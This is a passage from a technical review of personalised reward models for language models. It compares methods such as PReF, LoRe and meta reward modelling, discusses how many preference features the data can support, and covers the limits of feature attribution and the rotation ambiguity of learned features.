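With simulated users, 15 chosen questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed over 500. A language model then compared responses produced using the fitted weights with unpersonalised ones. On the data set of 84 simulated users, PReF's responses won 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning started at a similar rate, 78%, but stopped improving at 80%.

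On the simulated version of PRISM, PReF won 76.7% of the time after five answers, while responses generated from the instructions participants had written for themselves won 61.9%. This test cannot establish that people's choices are a better guide to their preferences than their own words, because simulated choices are more consistent than real people's.

### A test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on people. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT, and kept the features learned from the 84 simulated users. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used them to fit the volunteer's weights. The last 15 used random prompts and served as the test. The volunteers did not know there were two parts.

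In the test, each volunteer compared GPT-4o's default answer with a revision of it. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so they generated many revisions in random styles and picked the one with the highest reward under the volunteer's weights. Volunteers could choose neither response, which counted as a tie. The personalised revision won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

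That interval is about twice as wide as it would have been if all 420 test comparisons had been independent, so the volunteers must have differed a good deal. Results for 25 individual participants confirm this. Some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the simulated users' few traits, such as formality and humour, left out what the nearly indifferent participants cared about.

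Encouragingly, the result shows that features learned from artificial users can be of some use to real ones. But it is unclear how much of the 67% comes from personalisation. The volunteers had similar backgrounds, and a shorter or livelier revision might have pleased most of them. The study did not show each volunteer a response chosen with somebody else's weights, which would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of general appeal.

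### Features that earlier answers left open

Asking about the most uncertain pair works only if the estimate of uncertainty is sound. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a case where the estimate is unsound because the robot first learns from demonstrations, and people tend to neglect something when they demonstrate. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may steer it carefully around a laptop but forget how close it comes to a bystander. The standard method takes the weights inferred from the demonstrations as its starting belief, including a misleading weight on distance to the bystander, and uses its first questions to correct that error.

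Merker and colleagues first diagnose which features the demonstrations taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. They keep the inferred weights for the well-taught features, hold the weights for the irrelevant ones near zero, and treat all weights on the neglected features as equally likely. Almost all the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the usual rule of asking the most informative question selects questions about them. They scored each method by the true reward of the movements that its learned weights ranked highest. In simulation, their method scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a kitchen scene with two neglected features.

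The robot also explains which features it is unsure about and asks the person to focus on them. In a study with 12 participants, the new starting belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and the explanations made the questions easier to answer. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers gave the robot a correct diagnosis and told participants which goals to pursue.

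When only one feature had been neglected in the simulations, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the questions continued. Someone who attends only to warmth can show that they like it, but not how much brevity they would give up for it. One participant made a similar point, saying they liked balancing the features themselves. Merker and colleagues propose widening the person's attention as the neglected features become clear. Their features are distances and angles with obvious names, but a learned feature of text would need a name people understand before anyone could ask about it this way.

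### Accuracy for people outside the training data

In existing datasets, people have already answered whatever comparisons they happened to see, and the fit has to make do with those. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe in this setting on three datasets. In each, they learned the features from half of the people and treated the other half as new:

- PersonalLLM supplied 1,000 new simulated users with 9 comparisons each. Every comparison was between the user's highest- and lowest-scoring response out of eight, so the choices were clear-cut.
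- Reddit TLDR, a collection of judgements about summaries of Reddit posts, supplied 20 new annotators with 50 comparisons each.
- PRISM supplied 643 new people with an average of 3.87 comparisons each.

Using four answers from each new person, LoRe predicted 71.0% of their other choices on PRISM, against 61.0% for a single model trained on pooled data. That gain is large for so little information, since four yes-or-no answers can sort people into at most 16 groups. LoRe was equally accurate for new people and for those who had helped to train the features, while the two other personalised methods did worse than the pooled model for new people.

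Two later groups reran LoRe as a baseline. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) stayed close to the original design, with the same family of embeddings, the same rule for excluding people and 20 random splits. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model and had more comparisons for each new person on PRISM, about 9.6. The table shows percent accuracy for new people. The PersonalLLM figures are for the setting with the most varied users, and the Reddit figures are for 150 comparisons from each training annotator.

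| Dataset | Experiment | Pooled model | LoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | 86.4 | 93.3 | +6.9 |
| PersonalLLM | Lee and colleagues | 90.5 | 88.6 | −1.9 |
| Reddit TLDR | Bose and colleagues | 64.3 | 66.7 | +2.4 |
| Reddit TLDR | Cai and colleagues | 68.2 | 68.8 | +0.6 |
| Reddit TLDR | Lee and colleagues | 60.4 | 61.0 | +0.6 |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0 | 71.0 | +10.0 |
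| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2 | 63.1 | −1.1 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | −0.5 |

Neither group reproduced the gain on PRISM, and LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled model in both re-runs. Both groups were promoting their own methods, but that gave them no reason to favour one baseline over the other. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear, and until someone finds it, the safer reading is that four comparisons from a real person are too few for LoRe to improve on a shared reward. The re-runs also weaken the evidence that features can be learned when no two people have judged the same pair. On Reddit TLDR, with 50 comparisons per person, LoRe beat the pooled model in all three experiments, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs.

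PReF had a similar problem in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On the most varied PersonalLLM users, its accuracy was 94.4% for people in the training data but 81.1% for new people, well below the pooled model's accuracy.

Personalisation also helps less when most people agree about which response is better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both responses are of good general quality but only one meets a particular user's stated needs. On questions about lifestyle and personal development, a pooled model was right 57.5% of the time and variational preference learning 67.3%. The personalised method had no advantage on arts and entertainment. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot measure how well weights fitted to several of a person's answers would do, and it did not include LoRe or PReF.

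### Starting from what other people want

When a person has given very few answers, a sensible estimate would stay close to what most people want. PReF's penalty instead pulls the weights towards zero. Before Ana has answered anything, her fitted weights are all zero, so each response in a pair is given a 50% chance of being the one she prefers. A pooled model would already be right about 60% of the time on PRISM.

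Meta reward modelling, which Cai and colleagues propose, starts each person's weights at values learned from other people instead of at zero. For each person in the training data, it takes one gradient step from these shared starting weights, using a tenth of that person's comparisons. It then measures the loss on the other nine tenths and adjusts both the starting weights and the features to reduce it. The aim is for the weights to predict well after a single step. For a new person, the method takes one or a few steps from the learned starting weights, using that person's comparisons.

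Suppose the starting weights are (2, 0, 0), the average of Ana's and Carl's. With a step size of 1, Ana's answer to pair 1 moves them to (2.13, −0.11, 0.08). The weight on warmth still moves in the wrong direction, but the error is now small compared with the weight on brevity, which is about right.

The method also gives extra weight in training to people whose choices it still predicts badly after the step. With the same embeddings as LoRe, its accuracy for new people was 64.9% on PRISM, against 64.2% for the pooled model, and 69.5% against 68.2% on Reddit TLDR. When Cai and colleagues removed the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's. Removing the extra weight on badly predicted people lowered it by only 0.4 points. On PRISM, the learned starting point therefore accounts for most of the improvement over LoRe, and without it the method is slightly less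 accurate than the pooled model.

Variational reward factorisation, Lee and colleagues' method of representing each person as a bell curve, also draws on other people. Ana's curve combines one curve for each of her comparisons, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ²:

variance = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²), mean = variance × Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²)

Comparisons with a small variance count for more, and each new comparison makes the combined curve narrower. The person's weights depend on how closely this curve matches each feature's curve in position and width, so a new person needs no fitting. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, estimating the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that use gradient steps.

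For new people, the method's accuracy was 95.1% on the most varied PersonalLLM users and 61.6% on PRISM, compared with 90.5% and 60.2% for the pooled model. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was also smaller, at 2.7 percentage points compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. But on Reddit TLDR, with 150 training comparisons per annotator, the gap was slightly larger than the pooled model's.

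The variance formula contains the width of each curve but not the distance between them, so two contradictory answers narrow Ana's curve as much as two that agree. The contradiction can show up only indirectly, by placing her curve between several features and spreading her weights across them.

Estimating weights with a network can also introduce an error that more answers do not remove. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove this for a simplified one-layer transformer that applies a fixed linear rule to a person's average choice. As a preference gets stronger, the average choice levels off, so no single linear rule is right for both mild and strong preferences. Adding response times, which indicate how strong a preference is, removes the bias. The result applies to the rule they analysed, although they present it as a limit on what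 binary choices can reveal. If people do choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, logistic regression recovers their weights from binary choices alone, given enough comparisons that together vary every feature.

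## How many features preferences need

A linear reward function with only a few features cannot express everyone's preferences. Adding features lets it express more of them, but each feature adds a weight that must be estimated from the same few answers per person. The best number of features therefore depends on how much people differ and how many answers each person gives. The number chosen in published experiments ranges from 2 to more than 30.

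### Approximation error and estimation error

Approximation error is the error that remains when we know a person's weights exactly but the features miss some of what that person cares about. It is largest with no personal features, when everyone gets the same reward. Ana's and Carl's opposite views on warmth then cancel, as in the earlier example. Adding a single feature is enough to tell the two apart.

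Further features usually add less. The table of reward gaps has a row for each person, and subtracting the average row from every row leaves the variation between people. The best single feature explains the largest share of this variation, the next best a smaller share, and so on. A model that stops at d features leaves unexplained at least the combined share of all the later ones.

Estimation error comes from fitting the weights to a limited number of answers. When the number of answers n is large compared with d, the fitted weights scatter around the true ones with a covariance of roughly H⁻¹, where H is the curvature matrix of the logistic regression. For a new pair with feature difference z, the expected squared error in the predicted reward gap is then zᵀH⁻¹z. If new pairs resemble the ones the person has already judged, H is roughly cnΣ, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ and c is a typical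 value of p(1 − p). Averaging over pairs gives

average squared error ≈ trace(Σ(cnΣ)⁻¹) = d/(cn)

Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the error is at least about 4d/n. With 3 features and 40 answers, the predicted gap is typically wrong by 0.55. With 12 features it is wrong by 1.1, which is enough to reverse many predictions. (Ana's gap for the first pair in the earlier example was only 0.6.)

That calculation describes the average case. Shenfeld and colleagues rely on a formal guarantee for linear Bradley–Terry rewards, which Louis Faury and colleagues proved in 2020. If no feature difference is longer than 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, after every number of answers n,

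√((w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)) ≤ γ, where γ is of order d·log(n/δ)

Here w is the person's true weights, ŵ the fitted ones, and H the curvature at w. Squaring both sides and dividing by cn bounds the average squared error by a term of order d²/n, ignoring logarithms. The guarantee grows faster with d than the average does because it must hold after every answer, even when earlier answers determine the next question. By either measure, extra features make the weights harder to estimate.

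Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result about training. If everyone has the same preferences, a model that can distinguish between people cannot predict better than one that can't, and its error bound is generally worse because of the extra flexibility.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that eight features explain 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2% of the variation between people, and that each one adds 2/n to the error, measured as a share of the same variation. In the formula above, each feature adds an error of 1/(cnV), where V is the variance of people's reward gaps around the average person's. This is about 2/n if, for example, c = 0.17 and V = 3. A variance of 3 means that a person's gap typically differs from the average by about 1.7.

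The penalty for each feature is 20% with 10 answers, 5% with 40, and 1% with 200. The table shows the sum of these penalties and the variation that the features leave out.

| Features used | Variation left out (%) | Total error, n = 10 (%) | Total error, n = 40 (%) | Total error, n = 200 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 65 | 61 |
| 2 | 35 | **75** | 45 | 37 |
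| 3 | 20 | 80 | 35 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 | 92 | **32** | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 107 | **32** | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 124 | 34 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 142 | 37 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 160 | 40 | **8** |

The total is lowest at two features with 10 answers, at four or five with 40, and at all eight with 200. A feature is worth adding as long as its share of the variation exceeds the penalty for adding it. With 40 answers, that penalty is 5%, so the fourth feature, with an 8% share, lowers the total, the fifth leaves it unchanged, and the sixth raises it.

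With 10 answers, a model with five or more features does worse than one that uses no information about the person. With four answers, each feature carries a 50% penalty, so even the first is not worth adding.

The example assumes that the right features are already known and that nothing constrains the fitted weights. In practice, the features also have to be learned, although data from all the raters helps estimate them.

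### Simulated users with 13 hidden preferences

How many learned features a population needs is easier to study when the true number of features is known, as it is for the artificial users of Barreto and colleagues described earlier. These users like or dislike 13 properties that a program can compute exactly. Some properties concern only the characters in a response, such as its length or its share of vowels. Others concern grammar, such as the share of adverbs, or meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user gives every property a weight of +1 or −1 and always picks the response with the higher weighted sum, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The model has no access to the 13 properties and must learn its own features from the users' choices.

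Each user likes each property with probability p, so p sets how alike the users are. The standard setting was p = 0.7, with 60 raters for training and 30 answers from each new user. Each rater supplied about 3,200 choices. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs. The team then fitted weights for 500 new users and tested each set of weights on about 100 choices between responses outside the training data.

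With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the users became more varied. Models with fewer features were less stable. Accuracy also kept rising slightly with more answers per user, both with 32 features and with 128. The pooled model's accuracy fell much more as users became more varied. This was unavoidable because, at p = 0.5, each user is as likely to appear as one with exactly opposite preferences, so no single reward can be right more than half the time.

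Adding raters improved accuracy for new users but lowered it for the raters themselves, probably because the network had less capacity to fit each rater separately.

The next table shows how accuracy depended on the number of answers, with 32 features and the other settings at their standard values. The pooled model scored 62.6%.

| Answers from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
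|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 54.8 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |

With 5 answers or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the pooled one, as we would expect from the worked example. The jump between 5 and 10 answers is much larger than the steps on either side, and the paper doesn't explain why. The figure for 30 answers has a 99% confidence interval of about eight points either way.

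Accuracy understates how much the model is missing. If the true and predicted reward gaps follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the model picks the right response with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π and captures a share ρ² of the variation in the gaps. By this formula, 62.6% accuracy corresponds to about 15% of the variation. That is close to the limit for a pooled model, because the average user's weight is 0.4 on every property, and these averages account for 0.4² = 16% of the variation if the properties are uncorrelated. The 79% accuracy reached after 90 error-free answers corresponds to about 62%, so the model was still missing over a third of the variation.

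### Why 13 properties took 32 learned features

In principle, 13 features are enough, because every user's reward is a weighted sum of 13 properties. Barreto and colleagues do not explain why stable results required 32 features, so any explanation is an inference.

One likely reason is that the learned features are imperfect copies of the hidden ones. A small language model can measure length easily but may only approximate the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Combining several rough measures of the same property can give a better one, but this takes more than one feature per property. The slow improvement between 30 and 90 answers is consistent with this explanation, because tripling the answers should have helped more if the features were accurate and only the weights were uncertain. The fitting procedure may also have contributed, since each new user's weights received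 only about 384 small updates.

The other likely reason is that joint training is unstable. A model with exactly 13 features succeeds only if each one learns a different direction, because any duplicate leaves a property unmeasured. As a rough illustration, if each feature matched one of the 13 properties at random, 13 features would cover 8.4 properties on average, and 32 would cover 12. Real training isn't random like this, but spare features similarly reduce the risk of missing a property.

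Results from other methods suggest that learned features can duplicate one another. Lee and colleagues add a term to their training loss that pushes apart the curves representing different features. When they removed it, accuracy on the most varied PersonalLLM users fell from 95.3% to 91.7%. Shenfeld and colleagues initialize training with a singular value decomposition, so their features start as distinct directions, and they used only eight features for simulated users whose tastes vary along seven traits. They did not report results with other numbers of features on that dataset, so it is unclear whether eight was the minimum.

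Using 32 or even 128 features with only 30 answers did little harm, partly because the users were perfectly consistent, which made each answer more informative than a real person's would be. The short fitting run also acted like a penalty by keeping the weights close to their starting values.

### Other ways of adapting to a user

The same simulated users allow a comparison with methods that adapt more of the network, or adapt it differently. Refitting the last layer of a pooled model, the test described earlier, adjusts 1,024 weights on features that the network learned without rater labels. Barreto and colleagues also tried a non-linear method that adapts part of the feature map as well as the weights. They froze the language model, placed a small network with three or five hidden layers on top, and trained that network together with the new users' weights.

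| Method | Answers from each new user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | none | 62.6 |
| Pooled features, refitted last layer | 10 | 62.9 |
| Non-linear, three layers | 10 | 55.4 |
| Non-linear, three layers | 100 | 57.1 |
| Non-linear, five layers | 10 | 52.4 |
| Non-linear, five layers | 100 | 56.2 |
| 32 reward features | 10 | 70.5 |

The team attributes the poor non-linear results to having only ten answers to fit so many parameters. But ten times as many answers raised accuracy by only 1.7 points with three layers and 3.8 with five, and both versions stayed below the pooled model. The training procedure may have worked badly.

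Another option is in-context prediction, which changes no parameters. The researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's choices and asked each model to predict the next one. Both did little better than chance. To find out why, the researchers simulated a user whose choices depended only on GPT-4's helpfulness scores. Gemini predicted this user's choices 63.4% of the time with no examples and 62.0% with ten, so it apparently ignored the examples and applied its own standard of a good response. Both models date from 2024, and the result is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger.

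The reward features also worked well when the raters were not typical of the new users. The team kept new users at p = 0.65 and trained on raters with other values of p. Every mismatch reduced both models' performance, but the pooled model's fell far more, especially as the raters' p approached 0.5 and their likes and dislikes cancelled out. The team also had the 32-feature model select from up to 40 responses to each prompt, using weights fitted to 30 answers. Its selections scored higher with the simulated users than the pooled model's did, and its advantage grew with the number of responses available.

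### Reward models standing in for groups of people

Real users don't have exactly 13 equally strong opinions, so Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with published reward models, each of which reflects the average opinion of the people whose choices trained it. They used eight such models on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. In each round, one model served as the new user, with 50 answers, and the others served as raters. The reward features matched or beat both the pooled model and the refitted last layer in most cases.

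The comparison is harder on the pooled model than it looks. Because the reward models agree on most pairs, the team kept only pairs on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. With eight models, that leaves splits of 5–3 and 4–4. On a 4–4 split, removing one model leaves a 4–3 majority against it, so a pooled model that matched the majority's preference would always be wrong about the removed model. The refitted last layer is a fairer baseline, since it can also adapt to the new user.

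The researchers expect a larger advantage with individual people, since averaging has removed some of the differences between them. They may be right, but individuals also answer less consistently than a reward model, which always gives the same response the same score.

### Why the estimates disagree

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of features on their version of PRISM, in which GPT-4o played the participants, and used 40 answers from each new user. They measured performance by ROC AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Performance improved up to about six features and then levelled off. The singular values of the table of choices, which measure how much each successive component explains, dropped steeply at first and flattened at about the same point.

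Bose and colleagues chose the number of features for each dataset by cross-validation, trying values from 2 to 50 and keeping the one that best predicted held-out choices. They do not report which values they chose. Cai and colleagues, who tested meta reward modelling on real people's choices, found that going from one feature to two helped slightly and that adding more made no noticeable difference. They use two features.

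| Experiment | People | Answers from each new person | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated, with 13 equally strong preferences and no mistakes | 10 to 90 | Stable at 32 or more |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | PRISM participants, played by GPT-4o | 40 | Little gain beyond 6 |
| Bose and colleagues | Mixtures of ten reward models, and real people | 9 for the mixtures, about 4 or 50 for real people | Chosen between 2 and 50 |
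| Cai and colleagues | Real people | About 3 or 50 | Little gain beyond 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from who the people were. Users with 13 equally strong preferences have no minor features to leave out. If the properties vary equally, each explains about 7.7% of the variation, so the rule from the worked example would add none of them below 26 answers, where 2/n is 7.7%, and all of them above it. In GPT-4o's version of PRISM, a few features explain most of the variation. The count of six may reflect GPT-4o more than the participants, since one model produced all the choices and its reading of the profiles limits how many ways the choices can differ.

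How much people differ also matters. In Bose and colleagues' experiments with mixtures of reward models, a parameter controls whether a user follows one model closely or blends several. LoRe beat the pooled model for new users by 6.9 points in the most varied population, 6.4 in the middle one and 3.0 in the most uniform. As V shrinks, the penalty for each feature, 1/(cnV), rises relative to what the feature can explain.

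The small number of answers per person probably explains most of the result with real people. A PRISM participant gives about three answers for fitting. With so few answers, each feature in the worked example adds error equal to 67% of the variation, which is more than any of the features explains. Meta reward modelling avoids most of this error because it starts from shared weights and takes only one step, so extra features make little difference.

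With one feature, a person's weight can only stretch or reverse the reward scale, so everyone with a positive weight ranks all responses identically. Nearly all the benefit of personalising therefore comes from adding the second feature. On PRISM, the whole method beat a pooled model by only 0.7 points, and results varied by about half a point between random splits, so a third or fourth feature would have had to be quite important to show up.

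These experiments measure how many features the available answers can support, which is very few for most of the real people in them, so they don't show that human tastes have only two dimensions. None of the four combines a large, varied group of real people with dozens of answers from each. Reddit TLDR comes closest, with 50 answers per new person, but it covers only 40 annotators, all judging summaries.

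### Ways of choosing the number

Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that developers start by estimating the number of features from where the singular values flatten, which requires no training. This method needs many people to have judged the same pairs, and it can mislead in several ways.

The first problem is that the table contains choices, not reward gaps. Suppose that people differ along exactly two features, that their tastes and the differences between responses are spread evenly over all directions, and that nobody makes mistakes. The table of reward gaps then has rank 2. But in the table of choices, coded as +1 and −1, the first two components explain 81% of the variation, the next two 9% and the next two 3%. The extra components come entirely from reducing each gap to +1 or −1.

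Real mistakes blur this pattern and add noise. If N people judged M pairs by tossing coins, the largest component would still explain about (1/√N + 1/√M)² of the variation. For 84 people and 100 pairs that is about 4%, so a real feature with a smaller share would be hard to detect. The singular values also don't indicate how many answers a new person will give. They can be used to estimate the shares in the worked example, but not the costs.

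Cross-validation measures the two errors together if the held-out data comes from new people. Testing on new choices by the training raters can give the wrong number of features, because a model with too many may fit those raters well but fail on everyone else. PReF showed this pattern in Lee and colleagues' tests. Bose and colleagues do not specify whether their validation set contained new people.

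The held-out people should also give as many answers as future users will. A number of features chosen with 40 answers per person would be too high for an assistant that asks only 10 questions. The choice is also noisy when there are few held-out people. On Reddit TLDR, which has 20 new annotators, LoRe's accuracy varied by about 1.1 points between splits, more than the likely difference between five features and six.

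Another approach is regularisation, which means including many features and penalising large weights. In the worked example with 10 answers, suppose we multiply each fitted weight by s/(s + k), where s is the feature's share and k = 20% is the error added by estimating its weight. The first feature keeps two thirds of its fitted weight, and the last keeps one eleventh. The error from each feature becomes sk/(s + k), which is always less than the error of s from leaving it out, so including a feature never increases the total error. All eight features together give a total error of 49%, compared with 75% for the best choice of features without a penalty.

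A theorem by Barreto and colleagues supports this approach. For logistic regression on fixed embeddings, the main term for the model's complexity is 2W/√m, where m is the number of raters and W is the maximum length of the weight vector. This term does not include the number of features.

The ideal multipliers depend on shares that nobody knows exactly. An ordinary penalty has a single strength for all features, which developers usually choose by cross-validation, so the problems above return. If the penalty pulls towards zero or towards the average person, it also does the most damage to people with strong, unusual tastes. It shortens the list of weights only if it removes some features completely. A penalty on the sum of the table's singular values, the nuclear norm in the title of Lu and Negahban's paper, can remove features by setting the small singular values to zero.

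### Telling people apart and judging quality

All the shares above refer to differences between people. A quality that everyone values equally explains none of those differences, however important it is. If every user wanted correct answers to the same degree, correctness would rank last among the features that distinguish users, and a model that dropped it could recommend a false answer.

For the simulated users, if the 13 properties are uncorrelated, the average user's weights account for (2p − 1)² of the variation in reward gaps, which is 16% at p = 0.7 and 77% at p = 0.9375. The same 13 properties determine the choices in both cases, but a single shared reward captures most of the variation only in the second.

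A small d also doesn't mean that quality is simple. In meta reward modelling, each person has two weights, but each of the two features draws on thousands of internal values from a large language model. One of the features can be little more than the pooled reward, a single number that combines everything most people agree on. PReF's six features probably include something similar, because PReF decomposes the raw table of ones and zeros without first subtracting the average person's row. Even when a few readable concepts explain much of a dataset, they may describe what its raters agree on.

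The two jobs can be separated by writing each person's reward as a shared part plus a personal part:

r_i(x, y) = r_shared(x, y) + v_i·φ(x, y)

The shared reward can be as complex as the pooled data allows, since a new person doesn't have to answer any questions to fit it. Only the personal weights v_i are fitted to that person's answers, and they start at zero, so someone who has answered nothing gets the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues note that hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality are easy to add to a weighted sum. If these features have the same weights for everyone, they add nothing to the estimation error, and a few unrepresentative answers cannot turn them off.

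## Reading a learned reward feature by feature

When a reward is a weighted sum, the gap between two responses splits into one term per feature:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = Σ wᵢΔφᵢ, where Δφᵢ = φᵢ(x, y₁) − φᵢ(x, y₂)

The terms add up to the gap exactly. In the earlier example, Ana and Carl would both probably pick the first response in pair 1, and the terms show why. Both like its brevity, but Ana dislikes its coolness, while Carl likes it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so each term multiplies the odds by e raised to that term. For Ana, the brevity term of 1.0 multiplies them by 2.7 and the warmth term of −0.4 by 0.67, which gives odds of 1.8 to 1 that she picks the first response.

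We can also use the split to answer what-if questions. Ana's gap is 0.6 and her weight on warmth is 1, so she would find the two responses equally good if the second were 0.6 units warmer. For Carl, making the second response warmer would widen the gap. These answers assume that only the warmth value changes, but an editor who makes a reply warmer will often make it longer too, which also changes the brevity term.

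### Why a neural reward model is harder to explain

A neural reward model has no separate term for each feature to read off. Attribution methods are meant to supply such terms by assigning each input feature a share of the output. In SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, the shares sum exactly to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a baseline.

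*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions can add up correctly and still not show how a model responds to changes in its input. Among models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, two can have identical attributions for an input but respond in opposite ways when it changes. Without further assumptions, users of these methods cannot count on doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input raises the output.

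Suppose a model's score rises from 0 for a rambling answer to 3 for a compact one, then falls to 1 for a terse one. Measured from the rambling baseline, brevity is credited with +1 in the terse answer, although cutting that answer further would lower its score. This can't happen in a linear model, because each unit of a feature changes the score by the same amount everywhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the input and running the model again, many times. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this by rewriting responses to change attributes chosen in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose its own explanations, each naming a behaviour that is stronger in the higher-scoring response. Two rewrites then test each explanation. Adding the behaviour to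 the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that score.

Across three reward models, 19% to 23% of the explanations from Jiang and colleagues' method passed both tests, as did 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. The best trained explainer for each reward model reached 41% to 48%, so more than half of its explanations still failed at least one test. Some of the failures may come from the rewrites, since it is hard to remove one behaviour from a text without changing anything else.

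### When the split is informative

Splitting a reward gap exactly into feature terms is useful to a reader only if the features have recognisable meanings, a few terms account for most of the gap, and no two features measure nearly the same thing. A model with six unnamed features guarantees only that there are few terms. Knowing that feature 4 contributed +0.9 doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what feature 4 measures.

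Near-duplicate features can make individual weights misleading. If φ contains brevity and an almost identical feature called conciseness, weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all give almost the same predictions. Someone who saw the −3 on conciseness would wrongly conclude that the person dislikes concise answers.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measure this overlap with

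independence of feature j = 1 / ([C⁻¹]ⱼⱼ Cⱼⱼ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. The result is the share of a feature's variation that the other features cannot predict. For two features with correlation ρ it equals 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.19. They had a language model define features for four kinds of choice. Average independence was 0.90 for wines, 0.88 for moral dilemmas and 0.84 for films, but only 0.54 for responses from language models, where the 15 features included conciseness, structure and clarity. Almost half of a typical feature's variation was therefore predictable from the other 14. Other things being equal, overlap of that size makes the standard error of a fitted weight about a third larger.

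### The same predictions from different features

Even features that do not overlap have a more basic problem. Take any invertible d × d matrix R, replace the features φ with Rφ, and replace the weights w with R⁻ᵀw (the inverse of R, transposed, times w). The reward is unchanged:

(R⁻ᵀw)·(Rφ) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w·φ

This is the rotation ambiguity, although R can also stretch and skew the features. As an example, replace brevity and warmth with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Ana's weights change from (2, 1) to about (2.12, 0.71), and Carl's from (2, −1) to about (0.71, 2.12). For the first pair of responses:

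| | Brevity | Warmth | Scaled sum | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature difference | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Ana's weights | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Ana's terms | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Carl's weights | 2 | −1 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Carl's terms | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The terms still add up to 0.6 for Ana and 1.4 for Carl, so both splits are exact, but they lead to different interpretations. With the original features, Ana and Carl agree about brevity but have opposite preferences about warmth, and Ana accepts some coolness to get a short answer. With the remixed features, both people like both features and differ only in degree, and no term counts against Ana's choice.

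More data cannot show which version is right. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) proves that fitting weights by maximum likelihood gives the same predictions from either set of features. PReF's penalty on large weights does not distinguish them either, because Ana's squared weights sum to 5 in both versions. Two training runs on the same data can therefore predict equally well with features that do not match one to one.

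### What can fix the axes

Predictions alone don't determine a unique set of features, so developers have to add a requirement to get one. The simplest is to order the features by variance, as principal component analysis does. This gives a unique answer, apart from the signs, as long as no two components have equal variance. But the resulting features may not be meaningful. For example, if brevity and warmth have equal variance and are even slightly correlated, their principal components are their scaled sum and difference.

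Psychologists met this problem when they tried to reduce test results to a few mental abilities. Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount the dispute in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. In the 1930s, Louis Thurstone wanted each factor to be a scientifically meaningful category, such as linguistic or logical-mathematical intelligence, and looked for rotations in which most entries are close to zero. Henry Kaiser's varimax method automated the search in 1958. Critics objected that every rotation fits equally well, and in 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proved this for normally distributed factors. Practitioners kept rotating anyway because the results were easier to interpret.

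Rohe and Zeng argue that the practitioners were right under certain conditions. Independent factors look the same after any rotation only if they follow a bell curve. Given enough data, varimax recovers factors that are independent and have heavier tails than a bell curve. A factor that is zero for more than five sixths of people always has such tails, so Thurstone's search for near-zero entries was an indirect check on this condition. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) relies on the same condition for a variant that finds the axes one at a time.

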